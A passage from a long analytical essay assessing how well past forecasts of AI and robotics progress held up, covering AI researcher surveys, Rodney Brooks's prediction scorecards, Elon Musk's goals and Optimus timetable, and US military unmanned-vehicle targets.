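Levermore judged that AI had reached ten of the 32 tasks by February 2023, none of them robot tasks. He was 90% confident that the right number was between 7 and 15. The researchers had expected about nine, a figure Levermore calculated by giving each task a rough probability and adding them up. For example, 14 tasks at about 15% contribute 2.1, and five at about 55% contribute 2.75. The total for all 32 is 9.35.

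Levermore thought AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Errors in opposite directions like these can cancel out and leave a total nearly right.

The robot tasks improved the researchers' overall Brier score, which was 0.21 (lower is better). Levermore rounded the forecasts and raised any below 10% to 10%, so at five and a half years the race and LEGO forecasts were both 10%. Neither had happened, so each scored 0.01. The laundry forecast had just reached 50%, which scores 0.25. The three tasks averaged 0.09, far better than the whole list. But the median dates for the race and LEGO were still years away, so the researchers mostly got credit for not expecting these tasks too soon.

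Levermore also tested whether the researchers had the general speed of progress right by shifting all their dates. Moving them later by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and moving them earlier by the same factor gave 0.29. Shifts by a factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 and 0.24 respectively. He concluded that people should be a little more sceptical of forecasts much earlier or later than the researchers'.

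That conclusion depends heavily on the rounding. His 0.27 comes from treating every forecast as 0% until its 10% date, so any success before then gets the worst possible score. Drawing straight lines between the stated probabilities instead gives scores of 0.22 for the original dates, 0.23 for the later ones and 0.25 for the earlier ones. The original dates still score best, but only slightly better than dates 50% further away.

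Levermore compared the researchers' forecasts with a single random shuffle of them, which scored 0.31. With his rounding, 24 of the forecasts were 10%, seven were 50% and one was 90%, and ten of the tasks succeeded. The average score over all possible shuffles of these forecasts is 0.27, better than the shuffle he used, so his comparison also makes the researchers look more skilful than they were. About one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the researchers did. They probably knew something about which tasks would come first, but this is fairly weak evidence for it.

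The two verdicts that Levermore later revised were both about software. According to his note on the change, he revised the verdict on the game *StarCraft* to "not reached" after readers pointed out that DeepMind's program beat 99.8% of human players but not the champions. He revised the verdict on explaining a program's moves in a game to "reached" after readers pointed out that ChatGPT could explain chess moves.

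### The race

On April 19, 2026, a humanoid robot won a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. It steered itself, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). The human record was 57:20, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set in Lisbon the month before. China Today calls the robot Flash, while Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) calls it Lightning and identifies its maker as Honor, whose robots took the top three places.

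A half-marathon is 21.0975 km, so the robot averaged 143.4 seconds per kilometre, or about 11:57 for every 5 km. Joshua Cheptegei's 5,000-metre track record from 2020 was 12:35, and Berihu Aregawi's 5 km road record from 2021 was 12:49.

An average over 21 km doesn't strictly prove that the robot ran any 5 km stretch at that speed, but we can get close. The course divides into four stretches of 5 km and a final 1.1 km. Global Times reports that the same robot ran 100 metres in 8.94 seconds in August. Even if it had kept up that sprint for the final 1.1 km, which would have taken 98 seconds, it would have had to cover the other 20 km in 2,928 seconds, an average of 12:12 per stretch. So at least one of the four stretches took 12:12 or less, which is faster than either human record.

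The robot didn't race the fastest human runners over 5 km, but that seems a weak reason to reject the result. The question is about what a laboratory could do, and a robot that can run 21 km at this speed can clearly enter a shorter race. A better reason for caution is that both detailed accounts come from Chinese state media, which have an interest in a Chinese success. However, Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, also reports that a robot beat the human record.

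The first researcher answered on May 3, 2016, and the race took place two weeks short of ten years later. The median date among those who named years was almost exactly right, but those who gave probabilities had put only a 30% chance on the race happening within ten years.

A year earlier, the forecast looked much too optimistic. Mukherjee writes that 21 robots started the 2025 race and only six finished. The winner took about two hours and 40 minutes, or roughly 38 minutes per 5 km, which many joggers could beat. According to China Today, most robots could hardly move without remote control, and their operators guided them throughout. Over the next twelve months, the winning speed more than tripled.

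This shows that "feasible" is an awkward standard. If the winning team needed less than a year of work to get from the 2025 level to the 2026 level, the task was already feasible in spring 2025, about nine years after the survey, though few people watching robots fall over in Beijing would have said so.

### Laundry and LEGO

The other two robot tasks are harder to judge. Levermore and Alexander both marked them as not reached in 2023, but those verdicts are now nearly four years old. Alexander's table also made the laundry task harder by requiring the robot to fold as well as "the best humans" rather than a typical shop employee.

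Someone could test laundry folding fairly and cheaply by giving a robot and several shop employees identical piles of clothes, timing them, and asking a judge who doesn't know who folded what to grade the results. A company's video of a robot folding shirts can't replace this test, because without employees for comparison, viewers can't tell whether the robot is fast enough. The contents of the pile also matter, because identical T-shirts are much easier to fold than mixed clothes.

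Lack of interest does little to explain why robots have fallen short at folding laundry, since companies pay people to film themselves folding it so that robots can learn from the recordings. By contrast, Levermore's readers suspected that AI hadn't beaten people at the game *Angry Birds* mainly because no major laboratory had tried.

It is safer to count the LEGO milestone as not reached until someone shows otherwise. The robot must be able to build every set, and it must use ordinary hardware, which rules out a machine made specially for handling bricks. A video of a robot building one small set would be weak evidence that it could build the largest ones, where an early mistake can ruin hours of work.

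Because the evidence is thin, the table below scores laundry and LEGO both as feasible and as not feasible by mid-2026. It uses the probabilities the researchers gave for feasibility within ten years, so it needs no rounding or straight-line estimates. For example, laundry scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it wasn't feasible.

| Task and verdict at ten years | Chance from people who named years | Brier score | Chance from people who gave probabilities | Brier score |
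|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, reached | 50% | 0.25 | 30% | 0.49 |
| Laundry, if not reached | 90% | 0.81 | 55% | 0.30 |
| Laundry, if reached | 90% | 0.01 | 55% | 0.20 |
| LEGO, if not reached | 50% | 0.25 | 57.5% | 0.33 |
| LEGO, if reached | 50% | 0.25 | 57.5% | 0.18 |

If neither laundry nor LEGO was feasible, the people who named years scored 0.25, 0.81 and 0.25, an average of 0.44. Those who gave probabilities scored 0.49, 0.30 and 0.33, an average of 0.37. Both averages are much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. If both tasks were feasible, the averages are 0.17 for those who named years and 0.29 for those who gave probabilities.

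Among the people who named years, the result depends on laundry. They were more confident about it than about any other robot task, giving it a 90% chance by the date that has just passed. If it still isn't feasible in December 2026, the wait has been at least 10.5 years instead of the predicted 5.5, or at least 1.9 times as long. For the race, the ratio of actual to predicted wait was just under 1.

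The researchers may also have got the order backwards. Their combined forecasts put the race last of the three tasks, but it is the only one with a clear success. Running fast on a road proved easier to improve than handling loose cloth, for reasons that have little to do with how hard either is for people.

### Mathematics arrived decades early

The Putnam is an annual mathematics competition for undergraduates in North America. Among surveyed researchers who named a year, the median prediction was that AI would match its best entrants after 35 years, in 2051. In November 2025, DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student had scored 90. That was about nine and a half years after the survey, or 0.27 times the predicted wait.

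The theorem task was harder. It required AI to "routinely and autonomously" come up with theorems good enough for top mathematics journals and prove them. The median forecast was 2066. By December 2026, AI had settled several famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and these were much harder than the problems solved in most papers in those journals. AI had arguably still not met a strict reading of the task, because people had posed those problems and AI had not shown that it could routinely choose good theorems to prove. Even so, progress seemed to be ahead of the 2066 forecast.

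Respondents who gave probabilities had given each task a 5% chance of being feasible within ten years. For the Putnam, that gives a Brier score of (0.05 − 1)², or 0.90, and the theorem task gets the same score if it is counted as achieved. These misses are larger than any in the robot table.

In the same survey, the same researchers were far too pessimistic about mathematics, roughly right about running and possibly far too optimistic about laundry. Averaging these results would be a mistake, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out and make AI researchers look well calibrated.

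One simple explanation is that the researchers judged difficulty by what people find difficult. People find it much harder to win the Putnam than to learn to fold a shirt. The survey can't confirm this explanation, because the organisers asked for dates but not the reasoning behind them.

### Asking again

Researchers have repeated the survey several times. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, questioned a new group in late 2019, with some corrected questionnaires in March 2020. Their main forecasts came from 296 people, but each person forecast only three milestones, so there were about 36 forecasts per milestone. They asked when someone would achieve a milestone and make it public, which is much easier to check than the earlier question of when it would be feasible.

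The new group gave earlier dates for 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys, even though a public achievement should come later than feasibility. The 50% date moved 29.3 years earlier for the Putnam and 11.9 years earlier for theorems. Both were big changes in the right direction, made well before AI was any good at either. But the researchers also became more optimistic about LEGO, and so far that optimism has not proved correct.

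Zhang and colleagues counted the Atari task as reached in March 2020, agreeing with Grace rather than Levermore. They found that two of the 2016 milestones, Atari and poker, had been reached by the start of 2022, while the 2016 forecasts implied about four. The difference was not statistically significant because there were so few milestones.

A survey's "median forecast" can depend heavily on the statistical method used. In 2017, Grace and her co-authors fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers about Atari and averaged the curves, which gave a 50% date 8.8 years after the survey. Zhang's team used the same 2016 answers but took the median of the numbers that define each curve. This gave a date of late 2033, more than 17 years after the survey and nearly twice as far away as the earlier estimate.

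When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, the median dates were 2027 for laundry and LEGO and 2032 for the race, as Alexander reports. Respondents had put laundry five and a half years away in 2016, and in 2022 they still put it five years away. They put the race ten years away in both surveys. The 2022 forecast for the race was clearly too late, since a robot ran fast enough less than four years later.

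In 2016, the researchers who named years gave a median of exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, including writing a hit song and working out the physical laws of a virtual world. When people give the same answer for nearly half of a list, some of those dates will turn out to be right, which makes the first forecast less impressive. The mathematical tasks were different because researchers revised their forecasts for them. By 2022, the median date for the Putnam was 2027, only about two years too late.

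The largest survey took place in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 researchers from six publication venues responded, about 15% of those reached. Each task received around 250 estimates, compared with about 30 for each robot task in 2016. The larger sample shows much better what researchers believe, but it doesn't correct for errors that most of them share.

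The respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. These included folding laundry but not a new physical task, installing the electrical wiring in a house. On average, the predicted dates were a year earlier than in 2022. Compared with 2016, however, they were later for 15 of the 18 tasks that the organisers compared and earlier for three, even though AI had improved greatly in those seven years.

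### A year or a probability

In all these surveys, as with the Atari question, some people were asked for years and others for probabilities. Their answers should match. Someone who thinks a task has a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years should say "50%" if asked about ten years from now, and "ten years" if asked when the chance will reach 50%.

Researchers' forecasts depended heavily on whether they named years or gave probabilities. In 2016, people who named years gave a 90% chance that robots would be able to fold laundry within ten years, while people who gave probabilities put the chance at 55%. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group gave a 50% chance within 40 years and the second gave 30%. The effect was just as strong in 2023, when, according to Grace and colleagues, people who named years put the 50% date for such machines 17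 years away and people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

People asked to name a year usually give earlier dates than people asked for a probability, but not always. For the LEGO task, those naming years gave a 50% chance within ten years, while those giving probabilities put it slightly higher, at 57.5%. Levermore checked ten of the 2016 tasks and found that asking for probabilities gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

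None of the surveys tested why this happens, but there are some plausible reasons. Asking "how many years until" a task is done suggests that it will be done, so the person only has to choose when. Round numbers also come easily to mind. For 13 of the 32 tasks in 2016, the median answers were either 5, 10 and 15 years or 5, 10 and 20 years. Asking for a probability makes it easier to express doubt, because someone can write 10% without imagining when the task will be done. The dates in the question may also matter, since ten years looks short next to 20 and 50.

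Many respondents probably had no forecast in mind before they saw the question. Alexander compares this to opinion polls, where a small change of wording changes the answers of people who haven't thought much about an issue but not of those with firm views. A researcher who had worked out what a laundry robot needs, and how quickly each part was improving, should give similar answers to both questions.

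There is little evidence about which question produces more accurate forecasts. On the robot tasks, people who gave probabilities were less confident, so they did worse on the race and may have done much better on laundry. Averaging the two kinds of answer, as the organisers do, is a reasonable compromise, but it hides the disagreement between them. It helps to check both versions before using a single date from these surveys.

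### All tasks and all occupations

The gap was even larger when the organisers asked about the end point of automation in two ways. In 2023, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116.

These dates are 69 years apart, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. If machines can do every one of a plumber's tasks better and more cheaply, it isn't clear what part of plumbing a person could still do better. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible.

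The 2016 answers were also inconsistent. Among researchers who named years, the median time until a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks was 40 years, but for the job of AI researcher alone it was 50 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to differences between the questions. Before forecasting all occupations, people had to forecast four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined a robot performing surgery is likely to think of more obstacles than someone considering "tasks" in general. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that scientific work would continue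 without major disruption.

If the first explanation is right, the later date reflects more concrete thinking. It isn't necessarily more accurate, since the researchers also had a very concrete task in mind when they predicted that the Putnam was 35 years away. But there would be good reason not to use 2047 as a forecast of when robots will be able to do all physical work, because most people who gave that date had not first been asked to picture a robot doing any particular job.

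## Two public records: Rodney Brooks and Elon Musk

Rodney Brooks and Elon Musk have made dated forecasts about robots under their own names for years, so unlike anonymous survey respondents, they can be asked to explain the dates they got wrong. Brooks is known for caution, and Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, is known for bold promises. Nobody picked the forecasts in either record for how they turned out, so both records avoid the main weakness of lists of failed predictions. Brooks published all of his forecasts on one day, and reporters collected Musk's by going through 15 years of his posts.

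### Brooks's predictions of 2018

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published three tables of predictions, one each on self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. Brooks (2022) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he wanted to slow down expectations when many people thought truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. He promised to review the predictions every January until 2050, when he will be 95.

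Besides "no earlier than" and "not in my lifetime", Brooks used "by" a given year for things he expected to have happened by then. Some predictions have both an earliest and a latest date, but none has a probability. He has not changed the original wording, and each year he reviews the dates that have come up and marks them accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

Four of Brooks's dates for physical robots are now settled, and by his rules he was right about all of them. Two were for laboratory demonstrations, no earlier than 2025 for a robot that delivers parcels to inside the front door and no earlier than 2026 for one that can get around almost any US home. According to Brooks, neither demonstration had happened by mid-2026.

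The other two were dated 2028, and he closed them 18 months early. One was for the same delivery robot in regular use. The other was for a robot that could physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. Brooks argues that no robot can yet do even one of these tasks repeatedly, so none will do several of them by 2028.

Closing a forecast before its date is a bit risky, and Brooks could have waited. A few months after he closed this one, Amazon began its delivery robot trial in Austin. That trial is well short of what he described, so his verdict will probably stand.

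Brooks was also right about care for the elderly, partly because the research funding he had hoped for never came. He had expected funders to notice that people now aged between 40 and 65 will have too few care workers in old age, and to pay for the basic research. He had faced the same problem in 2022 with two predictions about cars, one on special motorway lanes for driverless vehicles and the other on garages where cars would park themselves. Neither had happened, mainly because nobody was working on them, and he asked whether he really deserved credit for predicting that. He deserves credit for the dates, but they are weak evidence that he judged the engineering correctly.

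### Forecasts that can fail in only one direction

Brooks (2026) concludes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his predictions "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". He finds this ironic because many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic.

His scoring rules make that verdict hard to check. A delay can't make a "no earlier than" or "not in my lifetime" date wrong, so only a "by" date can show he expected something too early. The table counts the dates in his 43 predictions and treats one unlabeled date, for a conversational AI system in 2025, as "no earlier than".

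| Subject | No earlier than | Not in my lifetime | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving, electric and flying cars | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Robotics and AI | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| Human spaceflight | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 37 | 6 | 10 |

So he could be wrong only by being too pessimistic on 43 of the 53 dates, and only by being too optimistic on the other ten. One of those ten was "by 2017", a year that had already ended when he published the table.

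The imbalance is even greater for physical robots, which account for ten of the dates. The only deadline among those ten is 2040, for dexterous robot hands to be generally available, and Brooks added "(I hope!)" to it. Under these rules, no outcome between 2018 and 2026 could have shown that he was too optimistic about robots.

The perfect record on the four settled dates is therefore less impressive than it looks. Anyone who had written "no earlier than 2100" for all four would have done just as well. If Brooks meant that each robot had a 10% chance of arriving before its date, and the four were independent, he had a 66% chance of getting them all right (0.9⁴). If he meant a 50% chance, that figure falls to 6%. The result suggests that his dates were on the cautious side, but it doesn't show whether they were too early by two years or by thirty.

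Brooks has tried to deal with this. Since 2022 he has sometimes changed his rating of an earliest date from accurate to "too optimistic" because the event was still nowhere in sight. He did this with the motorway lanes, which he had predicted for no earlier than 2021. He also describes two of his later dates for household robots as "in real danger" because there has been no laboratory demonstration. A delay can't make a "no earlier than" forecast wrong, so he evidently also treats these dates as rough guesses about when things will happen.

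Read that way, his verdict is reasonable. The date he gave for the demonstration of a delivery robot was seven years away, and almost nine years have passed, so the ratio of actual to predicted waiting time is at least 1.3. For the robot that can get around a home, it is at least 1.1. These are minimums, so his predictions may turn out to have been much more than "a little too optimistic".

The best evidence that Brooks was too optimistic comes from his spaceflight predictions, which did have deadlines. He predicted that by 2026 companies would be taking tourists on short trips to the edge of space more than once a week. Virgin Galactic last flew in June 2024 and has been building new vehicles since. Blue Origin paused its flights for two years in January 2026 to concentrate on the Moon. Brooks marked the prediction as missed before the year was over.

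Brooks may have been too pessimistic in one prediction about software. He wrote that nobody before 2023 would demonstrate a conversational agent that carried long-term context and avoided obvious repetition, and he put its deployment in 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had verbal habits and at first a short memory of a conversation, but chatbots with much longer memories were widely used by the end of 2024. The physical tasks in the same table had not arrived early, and the same was true of those in the survey of researchers.

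One-sided forecasts can still be valuable when other people expect the event sooner. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and in 2021 a critic cited this as proof that he was too pessimistic to be trusted on driverless cars. Brooks replied that the electric share had been 1.7% in 2020 and would have to double four times in seven years. In 2025 the share was less than 8.5%, so he was right about something that informed people had disputed. But measuring how good his judgement is would require a second date or a probability for each prediction.

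### Hidden help and shifting definitions

In January 2025 Brooks added a category, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something seems to have happened much sooner than he predicted, but a company delivered something different from what people had been promised. Most of these cases involve machines that seem to work alone but have people helping them out of sight. His main example is Waymo's taxis, which can get instructions from remote staff when stuck.

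Brooks makes a similar point about food delivery robots, saying that each delivery involves at least three people: one to load the food, a customer to take it out, and a remote operator who can take over. A human courier also needs someone to hand over the food and someone to receive it, so only the remote operator is hidden help. If each operator watches fifty robots, the machines are doing most of the work, but at two robots per operator the company has mainly moved the courier's job to an office.

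The category is useful because it records information that a simple yes or no would lose. However, it covers only events that came sooner than Brooks expected, so it can protect him from being judged too pessimistic but not too optimistic. Because so many of his dates are also one-sided, an achievement can count against him only if he agrees that it is genuine.

Brooks's 2018 wording can be used to check whether he tightens his definitions as robots improve. For the household robot, he specified "a robot" that can handle steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He didn't mention legs or wheels, so a judge would have no good reason to exclude a four-legged robot such as Spot. But it would have to cope with almost any US home, not just climb one staircase. When Brooks rejects videos of humanoids because they show film sets with wide walkways and no people, he is applying the conditions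 he wrote in 2018.

The prediction about elderly people is less clear, because the original text didn't say whether a laboratory demonstration would be enough, but in 2026 he discussed whether such a robot would be "deployed" by 2028. The ambiguity hasn't affected the result so far, because he knows of no solid demonstration either.

Brooks defends himself by saying that he holds companies to what they were promising when he wrote. If the meaning of "driverless" or "flying car" changes afterwards, he thinks he should still be able to claim he was right under the original meaning. He has also loosened a definition in a way that made one of his predictions more likely to fail. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 large US cities before 2028, and in 2026 he decided to count services with remote assistance. He still expects the prediction to hold.

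That is more candid than most people are about their own forecasts, but Brooks is still judging his own predictions, and he has commercial interests in robotics. One company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. Another, Robust AI, sells mobile robots for warehouses and factories. Brooks contrasts these robots, which need no remote operators, with Waymo's cars. An independent judge would be more convincing, particularly on humanoids, which may compete with Robust AI's robots.

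Brooks's record also depends on which questions he chose. In 2018 he nearly predicted when the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about the subject. That was sensible, but a forecaster who skips such questions will look better than one who has to answer every question in a survey. He also made no prediction about how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket. Total launches grew by about 38% a year, from 46 when he wrote his table to 582 by January 2026. Brooks says he did not foresee this at all, but it doesn't affect his score because he made no prediction about it.

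### Counting Musk's goals

Brooks mocks Musk's predicted dates more often than anyone else's, but the success that most surprised Brooks came from Musk's company SpaceX. In April 2019 Musk predicted a million driverless Tesla taxis by the end of 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee promised to eat every one that was on the road by then, but there were none.

Grind, Ewing and colleagues of The New York Times published a fuller record, *Elon Musk Laid Out 602 Goals. We Counted How Many He Hit*, in June 2026. 陈 (2026), in *马斯克，十五年画了600多张“饼”，实现不到三分之一*, describes their method in detail, in Chinese. The Times team went through more than 69,000 of Musk's social media posts from 2011 to January 2026, and 19 Tesla investor calls from 2021 onwards. They kept only statements about his businesses with a future deadline, and left out podcasts and press interviews, so the 602 goals are a large but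 incomplete sample of his promises.

The Indian broadcaster NDTV reports that Musk met about 19% of the goals on time, while about 35% were late or never happened. Another 33% were impossible to verify, because the goal was too vague or nobody had published an update. The deadlines for the remaining 13% had not arrived. That is roughly 114 goals met on time, 211 late or never met, 199 unverifiable and 78 pending.

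The 19% is a poor measure of accuracy because it includes goals whose deadlines had not yet passed. Without those, Musk met 19 of 87 goals, or 22%. If the unverifiable goals are left out too, he met 19 of 54, or 35%. The true rate for goals past their deadlines could be anywhere from 22%, if he missed every unverifiable goal, to 60%, if he met them all. The range is this wide because a third of the goals on the list are unverifiable, though 60% is very unlikely because companies usually announce their successes.

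It is also unclear how strictly the Times defined "on time". The Times gave separate figures for about 150 goals at SpaceX. According to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's missed goal habit is only getting worse*, SpaceX completed about 32% of these within a year of the target date, while about 19% were more than a year late or never happened. Counting goals met up to a year late as successes, that would be a success rate of 63% among goals with a known outcome. If the reporters allowed the same extra year in the overall count, Musk's other companies met only about 15% of their goals. If they didn't, the two sets of figures can't be compared.

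Musk seems to be meeting a smaller share of his goals. He met nine of the 13 that 陈 reports for 2015 and 13 of the 27 for 2020, but with so few goals the difference could easily be chance. The whole period provides better evidence. FlowingData, a data visualisation website, notes that Musk has announced more goals over the years, while the number he achieves each year has barely changed for five years. The falling rate may therefore mean that he promises more, rather than that his companies do less. He has also had less time to meet his recent goals.

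Another count shows how much the scoring rules affect the result. *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions*, on the satirical website MuskOmeter, follows 94 predictions, of which it has judged 73, and rates Musk's accuracy at 24%. It gives half credit for the 14 predictions that came true late, and apparently also for 5 partial successes, since that would produce the 24% figure. If only the 8 predictions that came true on time are counted, his accuracy is 11%.

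MuskOmeter also states that Musk's late predictions take twice as long as he said, on average. That average leaves out the 46 that have failed so far, so doubling his timelines is probably not enough.

None of these figures measures how accurate forecasts about robots are. The Times counted goals for six companies, including a social network and a tunnelling firm. More than 60 of the goals were about self-driving cars and 19 were about Mars. Musk's dates for humanoid robots need to be judged separately, because building one is a different kind of project from building a rocket.

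### The Optimus timetable

The table lists the main dates Musk has given for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and what had happened by early December 2026.

| When Musk spoke | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021, Tesla AI Day | A prototype in 2022, probably | Tesla showed a walking prototype in September 2022 |
| April 2022, opening of the Texas factory | Production of the first version in 2023, hopefully | Tesla reported its first production-quality robots in October 2026 |
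| April 2024, investor call | Useful work in Tesla's factory by the end of 2024, and possibly sales to others by the end of 2025 | Neither happened on time |
| July 2024, post on X | Low production for Tesla's own use in 2025, and hopefully high production for other companies in 2026 | Musk later moved outside deliveries to late 2027 |
| January 2025, investor call | Several thousand useful robots in 2025, and deliveries to other companies in the second half of 2026 | Tesla missed both |
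| March 2025, staff meeting | 5,000 robots in 2025 | Tesla cut the goal to 2,000, then cut it again |
| October 2026, investor call | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Pending |
| December 2026 | A useful robot at scale in the last quarter of 2027 | Pending |

The only clear success is the first forecast, which was for a demonstration. Tesla had a prototype on stage 13 months after Musk announced the project. Every date that has passed for production, useful work or sales was too early. This fits the gap Brooks describes between demonstration and deployment, and shows that a company can meet its first deadline and still miss the next by years.

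Between April 2024 and October 2026, Tesla's target date for selling robots outside the company slipped by 24 months. The date was 20 months away at the start of those 30 months and still 14 months away at the end. If the new date holds, the wait from April 2024 will have been 44 months, 2.2 times as long as first forecast.

Many of these statements were hedged, and a fair score should account for that. Musk called the April 2024 dates guesses. In January 2025 he said that Tesla's internal plan was for about 10,000 robots that year. He said it would probably not build that many, but would build several thousand, and that they would be doing useful things. Some later accounts wrongly score this as a forecast of 10,000. The forecast of several thousand useful robots still failed. *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (尝鲜派, 2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese financial site, reports that in January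 2026 Musk admitted that no Optimus had been doing useful work in a factory.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Tesla has since installed most of a production line in Fremont, California, in space where it used to build cars. The line is designed to make a million robots a year. Musk said on a call that reaching that rate would take at least a year because the design was still changing. He listed the AI, the mechanical design and reliability as unsolved, and said that a robot must not wear out after a month. An engineer on the call named the hands as one of the hardest parts.

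Tesla's Optimus line was designed for a million robots but may be making ten a week, and the company has published very little that would let outsiders check its progress. 易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla's report for the third quarter of 2026 gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue, and left the space for production capacity blank.

The newest forecast is also the hardest to score. Hale (2026) points out in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that Musk gave no number of robots. "At scale" could mean 1,000 a month or 20,000 a week, and "useful" is just as vague. In October, Musk had told investors not to expect large sales in 2027, which makes a high number less likely, at least for robots sold to customers.

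Tesla has no fleet of working robots to collect training data from, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. It could therefore build thousands of robots by the end of 2027 without any of them doing a job for a customer. Because of this, the number built is not enough to judge the forecast. One would also want to know how many robots outside companies have paid for, how many hours they work and how often people have to step in. Musk has promised a video of Optimus doing tasks that are not pre-programmed, but a video would not provide these figures.

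### What public dates are for

The dates Musk announces affect his own fortune, so they can look like advertising. He owns about a fifth of Tesla, and 陈 reports that analysts attribute much of its $1.3 trillion value to his plans for the future. The lawyer Sky Moore, who has reviewed Tesla's financial filings, told the Times that the market trades on what Musk says. *Tesla co-founder and CEO Elon Musk* (2026), a column in the Catalan newspaper Ara, argues that his wealth depends on expectations and that this is why he makes so many unsolicited projections. Tesla's profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 43% lower than a year earlier, and a date for a new kind of product gives shareholders a reason to overlook such a result.

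Musk usually faces few consequences for missing a date. In 2018 the US financial regulator sued him for saying that he had secured the money to buy out Tesla's shareholders, and he and the company paid $40 million to settle. But that case concerned something he said he had already done, and US law gives companies considerable protection for forecasts that carry suitable warnings.

Investors do not ignore the record completely. In April 2026, analysts at J.P. Morgan wrote that confidence in Tesla's distant goals was weakening. Yet The Irish Times' *The Cybertruck flopped, but investors are still buying Musk's moonshots* (2026) reported in November that investors were still backing him. Their choice may be reasonable, because people who bought Tesla shares early made a lot of money despite the missed dates, and an investor can expect Optimus to be years late and still think it will be worth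 a lot.

Musk's incentives don't prove that he exaggerates on purpose, and his missed dates could reflect either sincere optimism or salesmanship. In January 2025 he told investors to expect fewer robots than Tesla's internal plan called for. This is some evidence of sincerity, because a figure inflated for investors would probably have been higher than the internal one. His pay also depends partly on results. The package that Tesla's shareholders approved in November 2025, worth up to $1 trillion, includes a goal of delivering a million robots. But it also requires the company's market value to rise, and ambitious dates may help with that.

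Reporters have an incentive to repeat dates because "Optimus by late 2027" makes a better headline than "Optimus when the hands last longer." Caution can attract readers too, as Brooks's annual reviews show, and he admits that he enjoys gloating. He benefits from a reputation for realism, much as Musk benefits from one for vision. But a "no earlier than" forecast rarely embarrasses the person who made it, whereas Musk has given critics hundreds of deadlines to check.

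The usual defence of Musk's dates is that they make people work faster. Jon McNeill, Tesla's president from 2015 to 2018, said Musk always set extremely demanding goals because he believed small steps could not produce a big change. Teslarati, a website that covers Tesla, conceded in about 2017 that the company's cars had come late but argued that Musk had delivered most of what he promised. SouthGATV's *Elon Musk sets bold goals. But has he delivered?* quotes Musk making the same case in 2019: "Sometimes I'm not on time," he said. "But I get it done."

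This is probably partly true. Tesla did build the cars and SpaceX did build reusable rockets, and a team with a two-year deadline may finish in four years instead of six. We can't test the idea with the Times count, because nobody knows when the same products would have arrived under looser deadlines. Rushing can also waste time, for instance if a company builds a production line before it has finished designing the robot.

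The defence does not justify making the deadlines public, because Musk could give his engineers a demanding date and tell customers a more realistic one. Customers who believe the public date may spend money because of it. In 2023 he promised that Teslas with an older computer would be able to drive themselves, and in April 2026 he admitted that they would not.

In 2019, Musk said he felt "very confident" about driverless taxis the following year. Meeting about 20% of his goals would be excellent calibration if he thinks each has a one-in-five chance of success, but he doesn't talk that way. A factory manager deciding whether to wait for Optimus would do better to treat the end of 2027 as a "no earlier than" date.

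## Government targets, research roadmaps and long-range studies

Institutions also set dates for what robots will do, usually while spending public money or asking for it. A legislature or ministry can fund the robots it wants, which should make its targets easier to meet. But it can also lose interest, and then the date passes without anyone having to explain why the target was missed.

### A third of combat vehicles by 2015

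In October 2000, Congress set two goals for the US armed forces in the *Fiscal Year 2001 National Defense Authorization Act* (2000). A third of deep-strike aircraft, which attack far behind enemy lines, were to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of operational ground combat vehicles by 2015. Congress added more than $100 million in the first year to speed up the technology.

Remotely controlled vehicles counted toward the goal, so the Army didn't need vehicles that drove themselves. Even so, it had no unmanned fighting vehicles in regular service by 2015, though it had bought thousands of small robots, mostly for inspecting and disposing of bombs. The Pentagon had cancelled Future Combat Systems, the main program for building unmanned fighting vehicles, in 2009. The unmanned share of fighting vehicles is still nowhere near a third, so the actual wait will be at least 1.7 times as long as planned.

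The result for aircraft depends on which aircraft one counts. In January 2012 the Congressional Research Service reported that 31% of US military aircraft were unmanned, up from 5% in 2005, which is close to the target of a third, two years late. But most of the roughly 7,500 unmanned aircraft were Ravens, small planes that a soldier launches by hand, and the armed forces had no unmanned deep-strike aircraft in service.

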